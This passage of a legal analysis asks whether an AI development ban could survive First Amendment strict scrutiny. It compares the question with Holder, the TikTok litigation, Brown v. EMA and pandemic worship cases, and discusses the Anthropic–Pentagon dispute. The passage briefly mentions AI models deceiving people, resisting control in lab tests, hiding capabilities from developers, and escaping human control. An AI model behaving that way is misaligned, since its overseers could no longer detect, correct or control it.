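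The argument from secret intelligence is also weaker for AI, because much of the evidence about AI risk is in published research or the companies' own laboratories. The companies suing over a ban might know more about their models than the officials defending it, which would give a judge less reason to defer to the government. Before enacting a ban, Congress could strengthen its case by requiring developers to report test results and making detailed findings from them.

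The deference in *Holder* has another limit, which would apply even if a court treated AI as a national security matter. Roberts said that judges should defer to the government's factual conclusions, but not to its reading of the First Amendment. A court could therefore accept an official estimate of extinction risk and still rule that the ban restricted too much speech.

Recent litigation over Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows that judges do not always defer to officials who cite national security in a dispute about AI. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) traces the conflict to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a national security and supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

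In April 2026 a panel of the D.C. Circuit declined to pause one designation. MeriTalk reported that the judges did not want to manage how the military obtains vital AI technology during an active conflict. In August a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in a separate case, *Anthropic v. DOW* (2026), and found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company. The government was expected to appeal.

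Neither case concerned a ban on AI development, but the August ruling suggests how the government's own conduct could weaken its defense of one. The judge observed that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after acting against it, and that the government was still discussing work with the company on its new model, Mythos. Both were hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. A court reviewing an AI ban might be just as skeptical if federal agencies were still buying the kind of system banned as a threat to humanity.

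### Breyer's objection: where is the evidence?

Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, agreed that the government had a compelling interest in denying resources to terrorists, but he asked precisely how stopping these lessons would serve that interest.

Breyer went through the government's evidence and found little that addressed the question. The congressional finding referred to contributions in general. A House report explained that donated funds, goods or services free up an equal sum for terrorism. McKune's affidavit discussed funds, financing and goods. Money is fungible, but Breyer saw no obvious way for a group to turn a class on petitioning the United Nations into weapons, and nobody had offered facts to show that it could.

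Breyer was just as critical of the majority's examples. Neither Congress nor the government had suggested that the PKK might use the plaintiffs' lessons to stall for time in peace talks. Roberts had supported the idea by citing a book, which the government had not mentioned, about how the PKK once suspended its armed struggle and later resumed it. Breyer also wrote that by "relief" the plaintiffs meant recognition under the Geneva Conventions, not money.

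Breyer thought the argument about legitimacy would justify banning far too much speech, because almost any speech in favor of a group helps legitimize it. Independent praise, which the statute allowed, probably does so more than praise the group has arranged. Roberts answered that Congress had drawn a sensible line by banning only support coordinated with a listed group. Breyer considered that line arbitrary, since nobody can organize a class for a group without coordinating with it.

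Breyer's broadest objection applies directly to a publication ban. He wrote that there is always some risk that a student will misuse innocent knowledge, and that if informed speculation about that risk were enough, the government could forbid the teaching of any subject whenever national security was at stake. A paper on efficient training methods might help a reckless developer, but so might a linear algebra textbook. To answer him, the government would have to show that the particular findings it wanted to suppress made a real difference to the danger.

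Breyer would also have read the statute more narrowly, to punish this kind of speech only when the speaker intended it to assist terrorism or knew that it was significantly likely to do so. The majority rejected this reading because Congress had required only knowledge that the group was a terrorist organization or had engaged in terrorism. An equivalent AI law would punish a developer who released a model knowing that it was significantly likely to help someone commit mass murder. This would restrict much less speech, but it would not reach a developer who wrongly believed that a model was safe. People who fear losing control of AI worry about that developer at least as much.

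Breyer's dissent does not bind lower courts, but his insistence on specific evidence is closer to ordinary strict scrutiny than Roberts's deference, which *Paxton* described as an unusual feature of the case. If a judge decided that an AI ban fell outside national security and foreign affairs, the government should expect questions much like Breyer's.

### What the statute left alone

Roberts emphasized how little speech the statute restricted. It applied only to a limited number of foreign groups on an official list, and a listed group could ask a court to review its designation. It covered only speech made to those groups, or under their direction, or in coordination with them. Americans could still join the PKK, praise it, write about it and argue its case before the United Nations, as long as they acted independently.

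He also credited Congress with taking care. After lower courts found parts of the statute vague, Congress defined "training" and "expert advice" more precisely and explained what "personnel" meant. It also kept the exceptions for medicine and religious materials.

An AI ban could include some of these features. It could define the forbidden systems precisely, exempt medical and other narrow uses, and let a developer challenge a decision that its model was covered. But Roberts said the most important limit was the freedom to speak independently, and a publication ban would remove that freedom. The Humanitarian Law Project could presumably have published a handbook on petitioning the United Nations and sold it to everyone, even if the PKK bought a copy, whereas a researcher subject to a publication ban could not publish her findings at all.

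The majority expressly left this question open. Roberts wrote that the justices were not suggesting that a ban on independent speech would be constitutional, even if the government proved that the speech benefited foreign terrorists. *Holder* therefore gives very little direct support to a publication ban, however strong the evidence that the research is dangerous.

A training ban compares better because it would leave people free to discuss superintelligence, publish research about it and campaign for its construction. The government could argue that the ban, like the material support law, forbids one dangerous activity without restricting public debate. But the activity it forbids is much broader. The plaintiffs in *Holder* could teach the same lessons to any group not on the list, whereas a developer under the ban could not build a covered model for any customer or purpose.

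### Bioweapons and loss of control

Mark and Scher still see *Holder* as useful to regulators. They discuss it in relation to approval regulation, their proposed licensing system, which they think courts might treat as a content-based restriction. In their view, the case leaves room for a compelling interest in preventing speculative future harm, because the government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. The government faced a heavier burden in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher say that standard required the government to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

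*Holder* did not require an imminent attack. But a threat can be speculative in several ways, and the uncertainty in *Holder* was fairly mild. The PKK and the LTTE had already killed thousands of people and wanted to go on fighting, so the government had to predict only that more resources would help them do more of it. A forecast that an AI system will escape human control and kill everyone has no comparable record behind it, so a judge could accept the first prediction without accepting the second.

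Mark and Scher recognize this difference. They advise regulators to think of speculation as a spectrum and suggest that some courts may find loss of control too abstract, while AI that helps people make biological weapons is a closer analogy to *Holder*. Terrorist groups exist, and some would use a pathogen if they could make one. A model's explanation of how to make it would be expert advice in a fairly literal sense. Giving such a model to a listed group, or helping the group use it, would probably already violate the material support statute, which covers intangible property, training and advice.

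The analogy gets weaker once the developer releases the model to the public, because the developer has then coordinated with no one and most of the people who download the model are not terrorists. A government could reply that the danger is the same whether a terrorist gets the model directly from the developer or downloads it, but Roberts did not accept that reasoning for independent speech. He left open whether the government could restrict such speech, even if it would benefit the same groups.

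Relying on the danger of bioweapons could also narrow the ban that the government can defend. If the proven danger is that models will help people make pathogens, a court will ask why Congress did not limit the law to models with that ability. A biological attack could also kill millions of people without causing extinction. Preventing those deaths would surely be a compelling interest, but to defend a ban on all advanced training, the government would also need evidence about the other dangers.

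The loss-of-control case involves no hostile organization. The danger would come from the system the developer is building, so the Secretary of State would have no group to put on a list. The developer may also share the government's wish to avoid a disaster and disagree only about how likely one is. *Holder* relied heavily on the idea that a violent group taints everything it touches, and that idea has no obvious equivalent here.

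### Domestic groups and the Ninth Circuit

Roberts added that the Supreme Court was not suggesting Congress could extend the same prohibition to support for domestic organizations. This caveat does not protect every American speaker. The plaintiffs in *Holder* were American, but they lost because they wanted to work with foreign groups. Most of the companies and researchers that a US ban would affect, however, work inside the country, often with nobody abroad.

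The Ninth Circuit had to decide how much this difference mattered in *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Dep't of Treasury* (2011). The Treasury had frozen the assets of an Islamic charity in Oregon over alleged links to terrorism, and a local community group wanted to speak alongside the charity, for instance at a joint press conference. The court held that the group had a First Amendment right to do so.

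The Charity & Security Network, which follows these cases, reports that the judges distinguished *Holder* largely because the charity was domestic and its funds were already frozen. They also found no evidence to support the government's fears about joint advocacy. The government lost even though the case involved speech coordinated with a formally designated group, which is closer to the facts of *Holder* than any AI ban would be. The ruling binds federal courts in California, where several leading AI companies are headquartered.

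### Would a treaty bring the deference back?

A treaty would be the government's best chance to connect an AI ban to foreign affairs. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit training, as MIRI proposes, and Congress passed a statute to carry out the agreement. An American company that broke the limit would endanger an agreement with a nuclear-armed rival, and the State Department could say so in an affidavit like McKune's.

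*Holder* supports this argument. Congress had found that an effective response to terrorism requires international cooperation, citing the many multilateral conventions already in force, and Roberts saw no reason to question that finding. He also accepted the government's prediction that Americans who aided the PKK would strain relations with Turkey. Courts would probably give similar weight to a prediction that China would abandon an AI treaty if the United States stopped enforcing it.

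That prediction could help the government with several parts of strict scrutiny. It would give the government an interest in preserving the agreement, and the government could support that interest with evidence about other countries' behavior as well as forecasts about superintelligence. It would also weaken the objection that a US ban is pointless because the same work would continue abroad. And if the other parties had rejected a milder limit during the negotiations, the government could argue that it was not a real alternative.

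However, a treaty cannot override the First Amendment. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress from the restraints of the Constitution. Otherwise the president and the Senate could justify censoring Americans by first promising another country that they would.

In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the Supreme Court reviewed a Washington, D.C., law that banned signs near an embassy if they tended to bring the foreign government into disrepute. The government defended the law as meeting its duty under international law to protect the dignity of diplomats. The Court replied that an interest does not automatically become compelling because international law recognizes it. It applied strict scrutiny and struck the ban down, partly because Congress had already passed a narrower law against harassing diplomats, which showed that a less restrictive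 alternative was available.

Dissenting in *Holder*, Breyer conceded that courts might defer to the government about relations with Turkey, but he did not think other countries' displeasure could by itself justify punishing protected speech. Even on the majority's view, courts would defer to the government about a treaty mainly on questions of fact, such as whether the other parties would leave it or whether inspectors could verify a weaker limit.

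Judges would have more reason to defer to a treaty in force, with inspections and real obligations on China, than to a draft or a general hope of negotiating one. A treaty limiting computation would also be easier to defend than one limiting research. MIRI's draft limits both, and its research limits would again raise the problem of independent speech. Roberts had refused to say that the government could restrict such speech, even when it helped terrorists.

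## TikTok v. Garland: a forced sale upheld on predictions of future harm

When Congress passed a law against the video app TikTok in 2024, much of the harm it feared had not happened yet, as far as anyone could prove. The groups in *Holder*, by contrast, had already killed thousands of people. Two courts upheld the TikTok law. The first assumed that strict scrutiny applied, so its opinion is one of the best guides to how judges might treat a prediction of harm under that test.

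About 170 million Americans used TikTok at the time. Its parent company, ByteDance, has large operations in China, where it develops the algorithm that chooses which videos each user sees. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Joe Biden signed in April 2024, gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025 to sell the US business. After that date, app stores and hosting companies could not carry TikTok in the United States unless a sale had ended Chinese control, including any cooperation on the algorithm or agreement to share data. TikTok, ByteDance and several users sued, arguing that the law amounted to a ban because nobody could complete a sale in time. The government did not contest this in the Supreme Court.

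### Two dangers, neither fully proved

The D.C. Circuit decided *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* in December 2024, six weeks before the deadline for the sale. All three judges sided with the government. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for two of them, found it difficult to choose between intermediate and strict scrutiny. The law targeted an owner and did not mention any topic or message, which favored intermediate scrutiny. But the government defended it partly by warning that China might shape what Americans saw about subjects such as Taiwan, and that reason refers to content. He therefore assumed that strict scrutiny applied and held that the law survived it.

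The government gave two reasons for the law, and Judge Ginsburg accepted each as compelling by itself. The first was that China could collect data on Americans. The evidence for this was extensive but partly circumstantial. According to US intelligence officials, China had taken personnel files from the federal government, financial data on 147 million Americans from a credit-reporting agency and, almost certainly, health data on nearly 80 million from an insurer. Chinese law requires companies to give the authorities access to their data. TikTok's privacy policy listed browsing history, keystroke patterns and location among the data it collected, and former employees said staff had shared American users' data on internal systems that colleagues in China could access. TikTok called the concern speculative, but Judge Ginsburg thought it well founded and added that the government need not wait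 for a risk to materialize.

The other reason was that China could secretly manipulate which videos Americans saw. The government admitted it had no specific intelligence that China had ever made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. But it knew that ByteDance and TikTok's global business had acted on Chinese demands to censor content in other countries, and that ByteDance had an internal Communist Party committee with at least 138 members. Officials predicted that the company would try to comply if China asked for the same thing in the United States.

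Judge Ginsburg accepted this prediction too. He found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content at China's direction, and he thought US officials might lack American examples only because they could see so little. He deferred to their judgment of the risk, citing *Holder*.

The ruling would help a government defending an AI ban, because it means that a law can pass strict scrutiny before the harm it targets has occurred. But the forecast about TikTok went only a little beyond known facts. The company had censored videos abroad under Chinese pressure, and it might do the same in America under the same pressure. The closest equivalent for AI would be evidence that existing models deceive people or resist control in laboratory tests. Officials would then have to predict that much more capable models would do the same outside the laboratory, that nobody could stop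 them, and that everyone would die as a result.

Officials could also say of AI, as they did of TikTok, that they have found no proof because the danger is hard to detect. That may be true, since a model that can deceive its developers might also hide that ability. But if a court always accepts this explanation, it can never reject a forecast for lack of evidence.

In *The Exception That Persists*, Wang and Lee (2026) argue that courts defer to the government once it mentions national security, and so demand less evidence. Earlier cases of this kind dealt largely with physical infrastructure, such as equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Wang and Lee consider TikTok the first case in which courts extended the same trust to a law against a major platform for speech, and they warn against extending it further. On their distinction, a compute threshold is arguably closer to the equipment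 cases than the TikTok law was, because it limits what companies do in data centers, while a publication ban has much less in common with those cases.

### The security agreement that officials rejected

Under strict scrutiny, a less restrictive alternative defeats a law only if it would serve the government's goals equally or almost as well. TikTok could offer an unusually detailed alternative because it had spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a national security agreement with the executive branch.

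Under TikTok's final proposal, from August 2022, a separate US subsidiary would protect American users' data, and the government would approve the subsidiary's key managers. The American software company Oracle would inspect the source code, including the recommendation algorithm. The government could order a shutdown in certain circumstances, a power TikTok called a "kill switch".

Officials rejected the proposal because some American data would still have gone to China and ByteDance executives would still have directed the US business. Officials also doubted that they could detect violations, and they did not trust ByteDance to comply without monitoring. They thought China could exert influence through commercial features that a code review would not catch, even if Oracle could verify every line of code.

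TikTok argued that officials had misunderstood parts of the proposal and that the court should at least look into the facts. Judge Ginsburg replied that the disagreement was about judgment. Both sides agreed, for example, that the proposal provided for anonymizing data, and they differed only on whether someone could get around this. He considered it "wholly inappropriate" for a court to override the executive's assessment after dozens of meetings, scores of drafts and more than two years of talks.

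This way of applying strict scrutiny is generous to the government, which is supposed to prove that an alternative would fail. If courts defer to officials' judgment about whether an alternative is adequate, the challenger has very little left to argue.

He dismissed the other suggestions more quickly:

- Disclosure rules would not help, because users cannot respond to manipulation that nobody has detected.
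- The idea that the government could answer secret manipulation with speech of its own struck him as naive.
- A ban on collecting location and contact data would leave out many other kinds of data, and officials could not monitor it anyway.
- Keeping TikTok off federal employees' personal phones would not protect their families, or teenagers who might work for the government one day.

TikTok also complained that Congress had made no findings to explain the law. Judge Ginsburg answered that Congress does not have to compile a record as an agency does, and that members of Congress knew about TikTok's efforts to reduce the risk. So a court might uphold an AI ban without congressional findings, as long as the executive branch could supply the evidence.

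The negotiations may be the most useful part of the case for anyone planning an AI ban. If officials spent two years seeking agreements with AI companies on testing, security and shutdown, and concluded that they could not verify compliance, they would have a similar record to show a judge. Congress would have no such record if it went straight to a ban. Officials might even have a better argument about inspection than the government had against TikTok, because engineers can read TikTok's source code, but nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights.

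The government would find it harder to justify the same distrust of American AI companies. Officials distrusted ByteDance because China could compel it to cooperate and to conceal that cooperation. No foreign adversary has that power over an American AI company, and American courts can fine the company or jail its executives. The government would need another reason to think these companies would break their promises, or it would have to argue that even an honest company cannot control what it is building.

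Judge Ginsburg emphasized that his conclusion depended on the facts, and that the efforts of both political branches weighed heavily in it. President Donald Trump ordered ByteDance to sell in 2020, and the Biden administration later tried to negotiate. Congress then passed the law by 352 votes to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate, where it was part of a larger spending package. An AI ban that passed narrowly, or that the next president opposed, would have much less support from the political branches.

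### Srinivasan: a century of limits on foreign owners

Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed that the law was constitutional but would have applied intermediate scrutiny, and he saw no need to decide whether it could survive strict scrutiny.

He relied partly on history. Congress first limited radio licenses to American citizens and companies in 1912, and in 1927 extended the limits to companies with foreign directors or substantial foreign capital. More recently, federal regulators had shut Chinese-controlled companies out of American communications networks for the same reasons Congress gave for acting against TikTok.

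He also thought that neither of the government's reasons raised the usual worry about censorship. The concern about data had nothing to do with speech. The concern about manipulation did, but it applied to every topic and point of view, because Congress objected to China secretly choosing the videos, whatever they showed. He suggested that China might even want to promote videos hostile to itself, to create an excuse for acting against the United States.

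Under intermediate scrutiny, TikTok's proposed agreement hardly mattered. The law only had to avoid being substantially broader than necessary, so Congress could prefer a sale even if the agreement might have worked. Srinivasan's approach would help a government that persuaded a court to apply intermediate scrutiny to a compute threshold. The history of limits on foreign owners would not help, because it is no precedent for limits on what Americans may build.

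### The Supreme Court's easier route

The Supreme Court decided *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on January 17, 2025, a week after oral argument and two days before the deadline. The justices upheld the law unanimously, in an unsigned opinion that avoided most of the questions the D.C. Circuit had decided. They relied only on data collection, which they called a content-neutral reason, and applied intermediate scrutiny. They concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, so they did not have to rule on covert manipulation.

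The justices therefore never said whether the law could survive strict scrutiny, so Thomas, writing in *Paxton* five months later, could still count *Holder* as the only case in which a speech law had survived it. The Supreme Court neither endorsed nor rejected Judge Ginsburg's analysis, which remains the view of two appeals judges.

The Court was about as deferential to Congress's predictions as he had been. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data, since it had better ways to spy on Americans. The justices answered that courts owe substantial deference to Congress's predictive judgments, because legislators often have to act on forecasts they cannot fully support with evidence. Congress could act on a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China had not yet used ByteDance to get the data.

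The Court took that standard from two cable television cases that applied intermediate scrutiny, and it applied the same test here, so the sentence may be less useful to a government lawyer defending an AI ban under strict scrutiny. In rejecting TikTok's proposed alternatives, the justices noted that intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive means. They also stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their ruling and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

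Some scholars doubt that the ruling will stay narrow. Chemerinsky, in *SCOTUS failed to address whether Chinese access to TikTok data is real*, places it in a long history of judges deferring to claims of national security. Goldman, in *Supreme Court Upholds TikTok Ban, and Domestic and Foreign Censors Rejoice*, calls it a roadmap for legislators who want to restrict speech online. He expects them to copy techniques such as regulating who owns a media company instead of censoring it directly. That technique would be of little use for an AI ban, since a dangerous model would presumably be as dangerous under a new owner.

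### Gorsuch and the secret evidence

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning. He had "serious reservations" about whether the law was content-neutral and worried that arguments over levels of scrutiny can obscure the constitutional question. He explained why the law seemed valid to him whichever test applied.

Justice Gorsuch called the interest in keeping Americans' data from China compelling, and he considered several alternatives, which the majority had not done. In his view, warning users would not protect people whose details were in someone else's contact list. Criminal penalties for sending data abroad would not deter Chinese agents, and TikTok's software was so large and complex that investigators might never detect a violation. Enforcing such a rule might also require the government to monitor Americans' data, which would create its own constitutional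 problem. He concluded that the problem appeared real and the response constitutional, though with some hesitation because he had had so little time.

Gorsuch came closer than any other justice in the case to applying strict scrutiny to a forecast, though he never said that he was applying it and no other justice joined his opinion. He accepted that judging what a foreign adversary may do involves a good deal of prophecy, but the record that the government had built over years persuaded him.

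He was much less receptive to the government's other reason, preventing covert manipulation. He wrote that what one person calls covert manipulation another may call "editorial discretion", which Americans may exercise together with a foreign adversary. He distinguished between speaking in favor of an adversary and letting it spy on Americans. An AI ban would meet the same objection if it rested on what models might persuade people to believe, but it would be easier to defend if it rested on what models might do, such as attack computer networks.

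Gorsuch was also pleased that the Court had ignored the government's classified evidence, which TikTok's lawyers could not see. The D.C. Circuit had likewise decided the case only on public filings, although members of Congress had received classified briefings before they voted. A government defending an AI ban should therefore not expect secret intelligence to make up for weak public evidence, though it may not need secret intelligence to win.

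### A foreign owner and a possible buyer

Both courts gave considerable weight to China's role. Foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so ByteDance could not claim a right to choose from Beijing which videos Americans see. The D.C. Circuit also largely blamed China for the burden on users, because China had restricted exports of the technology a buyer would want. In an AI case, the company that wanted to train the model would usually be American, and Congress would impose the burden.

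The possibility of a sale mattered at least as much. Judge Ginsburg thought the law was narrowly tailored because it removed only Chinese control. After a sale, the new owner could show the same videos, and Americans could still post and watch whatever they liked, including Chinese propaganda. The Supreme Court made a similar point when it called the law a conditional ban.

ByteDance could lift the TikTok ban itself by selling TikTok, but a permanent ban on superintelligence would give AI companies no similar option. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill comes a little closer because it would eventually end, but companies would still have to wait for the government to act. A law more like the TikTok one would bar only developers controlled by a foreign adversary. It would be easier to defend but would do little about extinction risk, which doesn't depend on who owns the company.

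### A law that two presidents did not enforce

Biden, whose term ended the day after the deadline, said he would not enforce the law (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). TikTok shut down only briefly. After taking office, Trump suspended enforcement for 75 days, then extended the suspension four more times. Lawfare pointed out that the law allowed only one 90-day extension, and only if a sale was in progress. The attorney general, Pam Bondi, sent letters to companies such as Apple and Google about their continued business with TikTok. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, writes that the letters' legal theory would let a president nullify Congress's foreign affairs powers whenever they were inconvenient.

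In September 2025 Trump certified a deal to sell TikTok, and the parties completed it in January 2026. The radio station WHMI reports that American and global investors own 80.1% of the new joint venture and ByteDance owns 19.9%, just under the 20% stake that the law treats as foreign control. Klonick and Rozenshtein (2025) doubted that the public would ever learn whether the deal complied with the law. The Justice Department was satisfied that it did, and in August 2026 the White House budget director told federal agencies that TikTok was allowed back on government devices (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*).

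Several critics think the delay discredits the original alarm. The harshest, Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek and Jameel Jaffer, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The US Supreme Court's TikTok ruling is a scandal* (December 2025) that Trump's refusal to enforce the law made a mockery of the government's claim of urgency and of the Court that deferred to it. They concede that the justices could not have predicted this, but they want judges in later national security cases to remember the episode as a warning. They add that the law gave the president power over a major speech platform, which he could force offline whenever he chose. Lyons (2025), in *So, Are We Gonna Ban TikTok, Or…?*, found it hard to reconcile months of inaction with the dangers the Court had relied on.

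These critics had opposed the law from the start, and Jaffer had filed a brief supporting TikTok. Their argument is also weaker than it may seem, because a president can ignore a real danger, and the threat of a ban may have finally led to the sale. Neither court found that the harm was imminent. Both rulings have the same legal force as they did in January 2025.

But judges' deference to the government depends on trust, and the justices decided a major case in a week because of a deadline that neither president enforced. Challengers to an AI ban would surely remind a judge of that. The government's own conduct would matter, as in the Anthropic dispute. If the government won its case and then let companies keep training for a year, the next judge would have good reason to doubt its forecast.

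## Violent video games and pandemic worship limits: two restrictions that failed

Judges accepted the government's forecasts about foreign enemies in *Holder* and the TikTok litigation, but they did not give states similar trust in two domestic disputes over video games and COVID-19. California lost because it could not prove that violent games harmed children. The Supreme Court also blocked New York's limits on worship, even though the state could easily prove that the virus was killing people, because the limits were poorly tailored to that danger. An AI ban could likewise fail for lack of proof or for poor tailoring.

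### California's evidence against violent games

In 2005 California made it illegal to sell or rent violent video games to anyone under 18. The law covered games that let a player kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being, if the game also appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors, offended community standards and had no serious value for them. Sellers faced fines of up to $1,000. Game and software companies sued before the state could enforce the law. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against California by a vote of 7 to 2.

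Justice Scalia, writing for five of the seven, reasoned that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books and films do. A law that singled out games for their violent content therefore had to survive strict scrutiny. California needed to identify an actual problem and show that restricting speech was actually necessary to solve it.

The state relied mainly on research by the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few others. In some of the experiments, children who had just played a violent game felt more aggressive or made louder noises for a few minutes than children who had just played a nonviolent one. In one study, children who had played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Scalia thought that common sense could have predicted this result, and that preventing it was not a compelling interest.

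Anderson's testimony in a similar lawsuit hurt the state more. He had said that the games affected children's behavior about as much as violence on television did. He also conceded that researchers had found the same effects when children watched Bugs Bunny cartoons, played *Sonic the Hedgehog* (a game rated suitable for everyone) or looked at a picture of a gun. Scalia added that nearly all of the research showed correlation, not causation. The correlation could exist because aggressive children prefer violent games.

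### Who loses when the experts disagree

California conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. It argued that it did not need one, because a legislature may make a predictive judgment when studies conflict. It cited *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994) for this point, one of the cable television cases that the justices later used in the TikTok ruling.

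Scalia answered that *Turner* had applied intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny the state "bears the risk of uncertainty", so ambiguous proof is not enough. He noted that Justice Breyer, who wanted to uphold the law, admitted he could not say which studies were right. Justice Samuel Alito was not sure whether games differed from older media in a way that mattered, and Scalia wrote that if Alito had such doubt, California had plainly failed the test.

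This part of *Brown* may be the greatest obstacle that any of the cases poses to an AI ban. Respected researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will kill everyone, and a judge who could not tell who was right would have to rule against the government.

The amount of proof the rule requires is less clear. According to *An Actual Problem in First Amendment Jurisprudence*, a law review article on the case's early influence, the Supreme Court had never before used the phrase "direct causal link" in a free speech case. A year later, the lead opinion in *United States v. Alvarez* repeated the phrase as a requirement when the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. But Scalia had taken the phrase from California's concession and did not explain how direct the link must be. Read literally, the requirement would defeat almost any law against a harm that has not happened yet.

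Calvert, Bunker and Bissell, who studied what *Brown* means for social science in court, suggest that the majority may have set too high a standard. Alito raised a similar concern, predicting that many people would read the opinion as forbidding any regulation of minors' access to violent games without evidence that "may not be realistically obtainable". Evidence about extinction is far harder to obtain. Psychologists can follow children for years to see who becomes violent, but nobody would survive human extinction to study it.

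*Brown* is hard to reconcile with *Holder*, which the Court decided a year earlier and in which the majority let the government rely on informed judgment in place of concrete evidence. Scalia was in the majority both times. Breyer also seemed to change his position. He had demanded specific evidence about the PKK in *Holder* but was willing to trust California about video games in *Brown*, where he cited *Holder* as an example of the Court deferring to the government while applying strict scrutiny.

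The most natural explanation is that *Holder*, unlike *Brown*, concerned national security and foreign affairs. If so, a judge who classified an AI ban as a domestic safety law would require the kind of proof that California lacked.

### Cartoons, aunts and uncles

Scalia also found the law "wildly underinclusive", which he considered enough to defeat it even if the studies had been strong. California did not restrict cartoons, games for young children or pictures of guns, though its own leading expert attributed the same effects to them. This made Scalia suspect that the state disliked game makers.

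The law also let children have these games if a parent, aunt or uncle agreed, and shops did not have to check that the adult was a relative. Scalia wrote that this was no way to address a serious social problem. An AI ban would face the same objection if companies could avoid it too easily, for instance by filing a form declaring their models safe.

Challengers would also point out that a US ban leaves Chinese developers free to continue. The government has a better answer to this than California had for choosing not to restrict cartoons, because Congress cannot pass laws for China. The gap is therefore weak evidence about Congress's motives, but it still limits how much the ban can achieve.

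California's other defense was that the law helped parents control what their children played. Scalia found it overinclusive, because some of the affected children had parents who did not mind the games. He also thought the industry's voluntary ratings already gave parents most of that control. The Federal Trade Commission had found in 2009 that game companies were better than film and music companies at keeping adult products from children. About 20% of those under 17 could still buy games rated for older players, but Scalia wrote that the government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point by which its goals are advanced".

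AI companies would quote that sentence to defend their own voluntary safety testing. The government would reply that some percentage points matter more than others. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the probability of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. The strength of that reply depends on the evidence that a ban would reduce the risk by that much more than voluntary testing does.

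Alito also saw a weakness in relying on voluntary measures. The game industry had created its ratings when it feared federal regulation, and the Court's broad ruling had largely removed that threat. In 2004, a year before California acted, 69% of unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 were able to buy the restricted games. The government could argue that AI companies' promises would similarly weaken once a court ruled out a ban.

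### Breyer's lists and Alito's caution

Breyer also applied a strict standard, but he used it to weigh the law's harm to speech against its benefits. He thought the harm was modest because any child could still get any game with a parent's help.

With the help of the Supreme Court's library, he compiled two lists of peer-reviewed articles, one supporting the claim that violent games cause psychological harm and one rejecting or failing to support it. The supporting research was stronger than Scalia's account suggests. Researchers in several countries had followed young people over time and found that those who played more violent games became more aggressive. Others had randomly assigned people to violent or nonviolent games, a standard way to separate causation from correlation. A 2010 review that pooled many studies called the games a causal risk factor for long-term harm.

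Breyer accepted that other experts disputed all of this and that he lacked the training to settle it. But the country's main associations of pediatricians, psychologists and psychiatrists had warned that violent interactive media could harm children, perhaps more than television did, and he would have deferred to an elected legislature that agreed with them. Scalia objected that the great majority of this research was outside the record.

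A government defending an AI ban would much prefer Breyer's approach, because it could win without proving the skeptics wrong, as long as a substantial body of research and expert institutions took the danger seriously. But no other justice joined his dissent. Justice Thomas also voted to uphold the law, but because he thought children have no constitutional right to receive speech without their parents' consent. Breyer also stressed how little the California law restricted. A ban that stopped a whole field of research and sent violators to prison would be much harder to justify under his approach.

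Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid, but only because it was too vague. He reasoned that sellers couldn't be expected to know what counted as a "deviant" or "morbid" interest in violence when society has long accepted a good deal of killing in children's entertainment. Developers could reasonably disagree about whether a system exceeds human performance in "most" domains, so the AI bill from Sanders and Casar might also be too vague, a problem that a compute threshold would avoid.

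Alito also criticized the majority for assuming that a new technology is fundamentally the same as an old one. He thought some effects might become apparent only with time, and that legislators might be better placed than judges to foresee them. Scalia had compared the campaign against video games with earlier alarms over dime novels, films, radio dramas and comic books. In 1954 a psychiatrist told a Senate committee that no home was secure while crime comics existed. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) describes today's fears as the latest in a long line of panics over communications technology.

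The comparison to comic books is fair for worries about what chatbots might say to their users, but much weaker for fears of extinction. Critics of comic books feared what readers would do after reading them, whereas people who fear losing control of AI worry about what the system itself might do.

### Deference early in the pandemic, and less of it later

At first, judges were very willing to trust officials about COVID-19. In May 2020, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit refused to free a California church from the state's restrictions on worship services. Its opinion in *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (2020) quoted Justice Robert Jackson's warning that overly doctrinaire judges could turn the Bill of Rights into "a suicide pact". Government lawyers would surely repeat that line in a case about extinction.

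In *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court also refused, by five votes to four, to block California's limits on worship services. By then the state allowed services at up to 25% of a building's capacity, with a maximum of 100 people. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, in a concurrence that no other justice joined, that officials' latitude must be especially broad when they act amid "medical and scientific uncertainties", and that unelected judges lack the expertise to second-guess them. At the time, COVID-19 had no known cure, effective treatment or vaccine.

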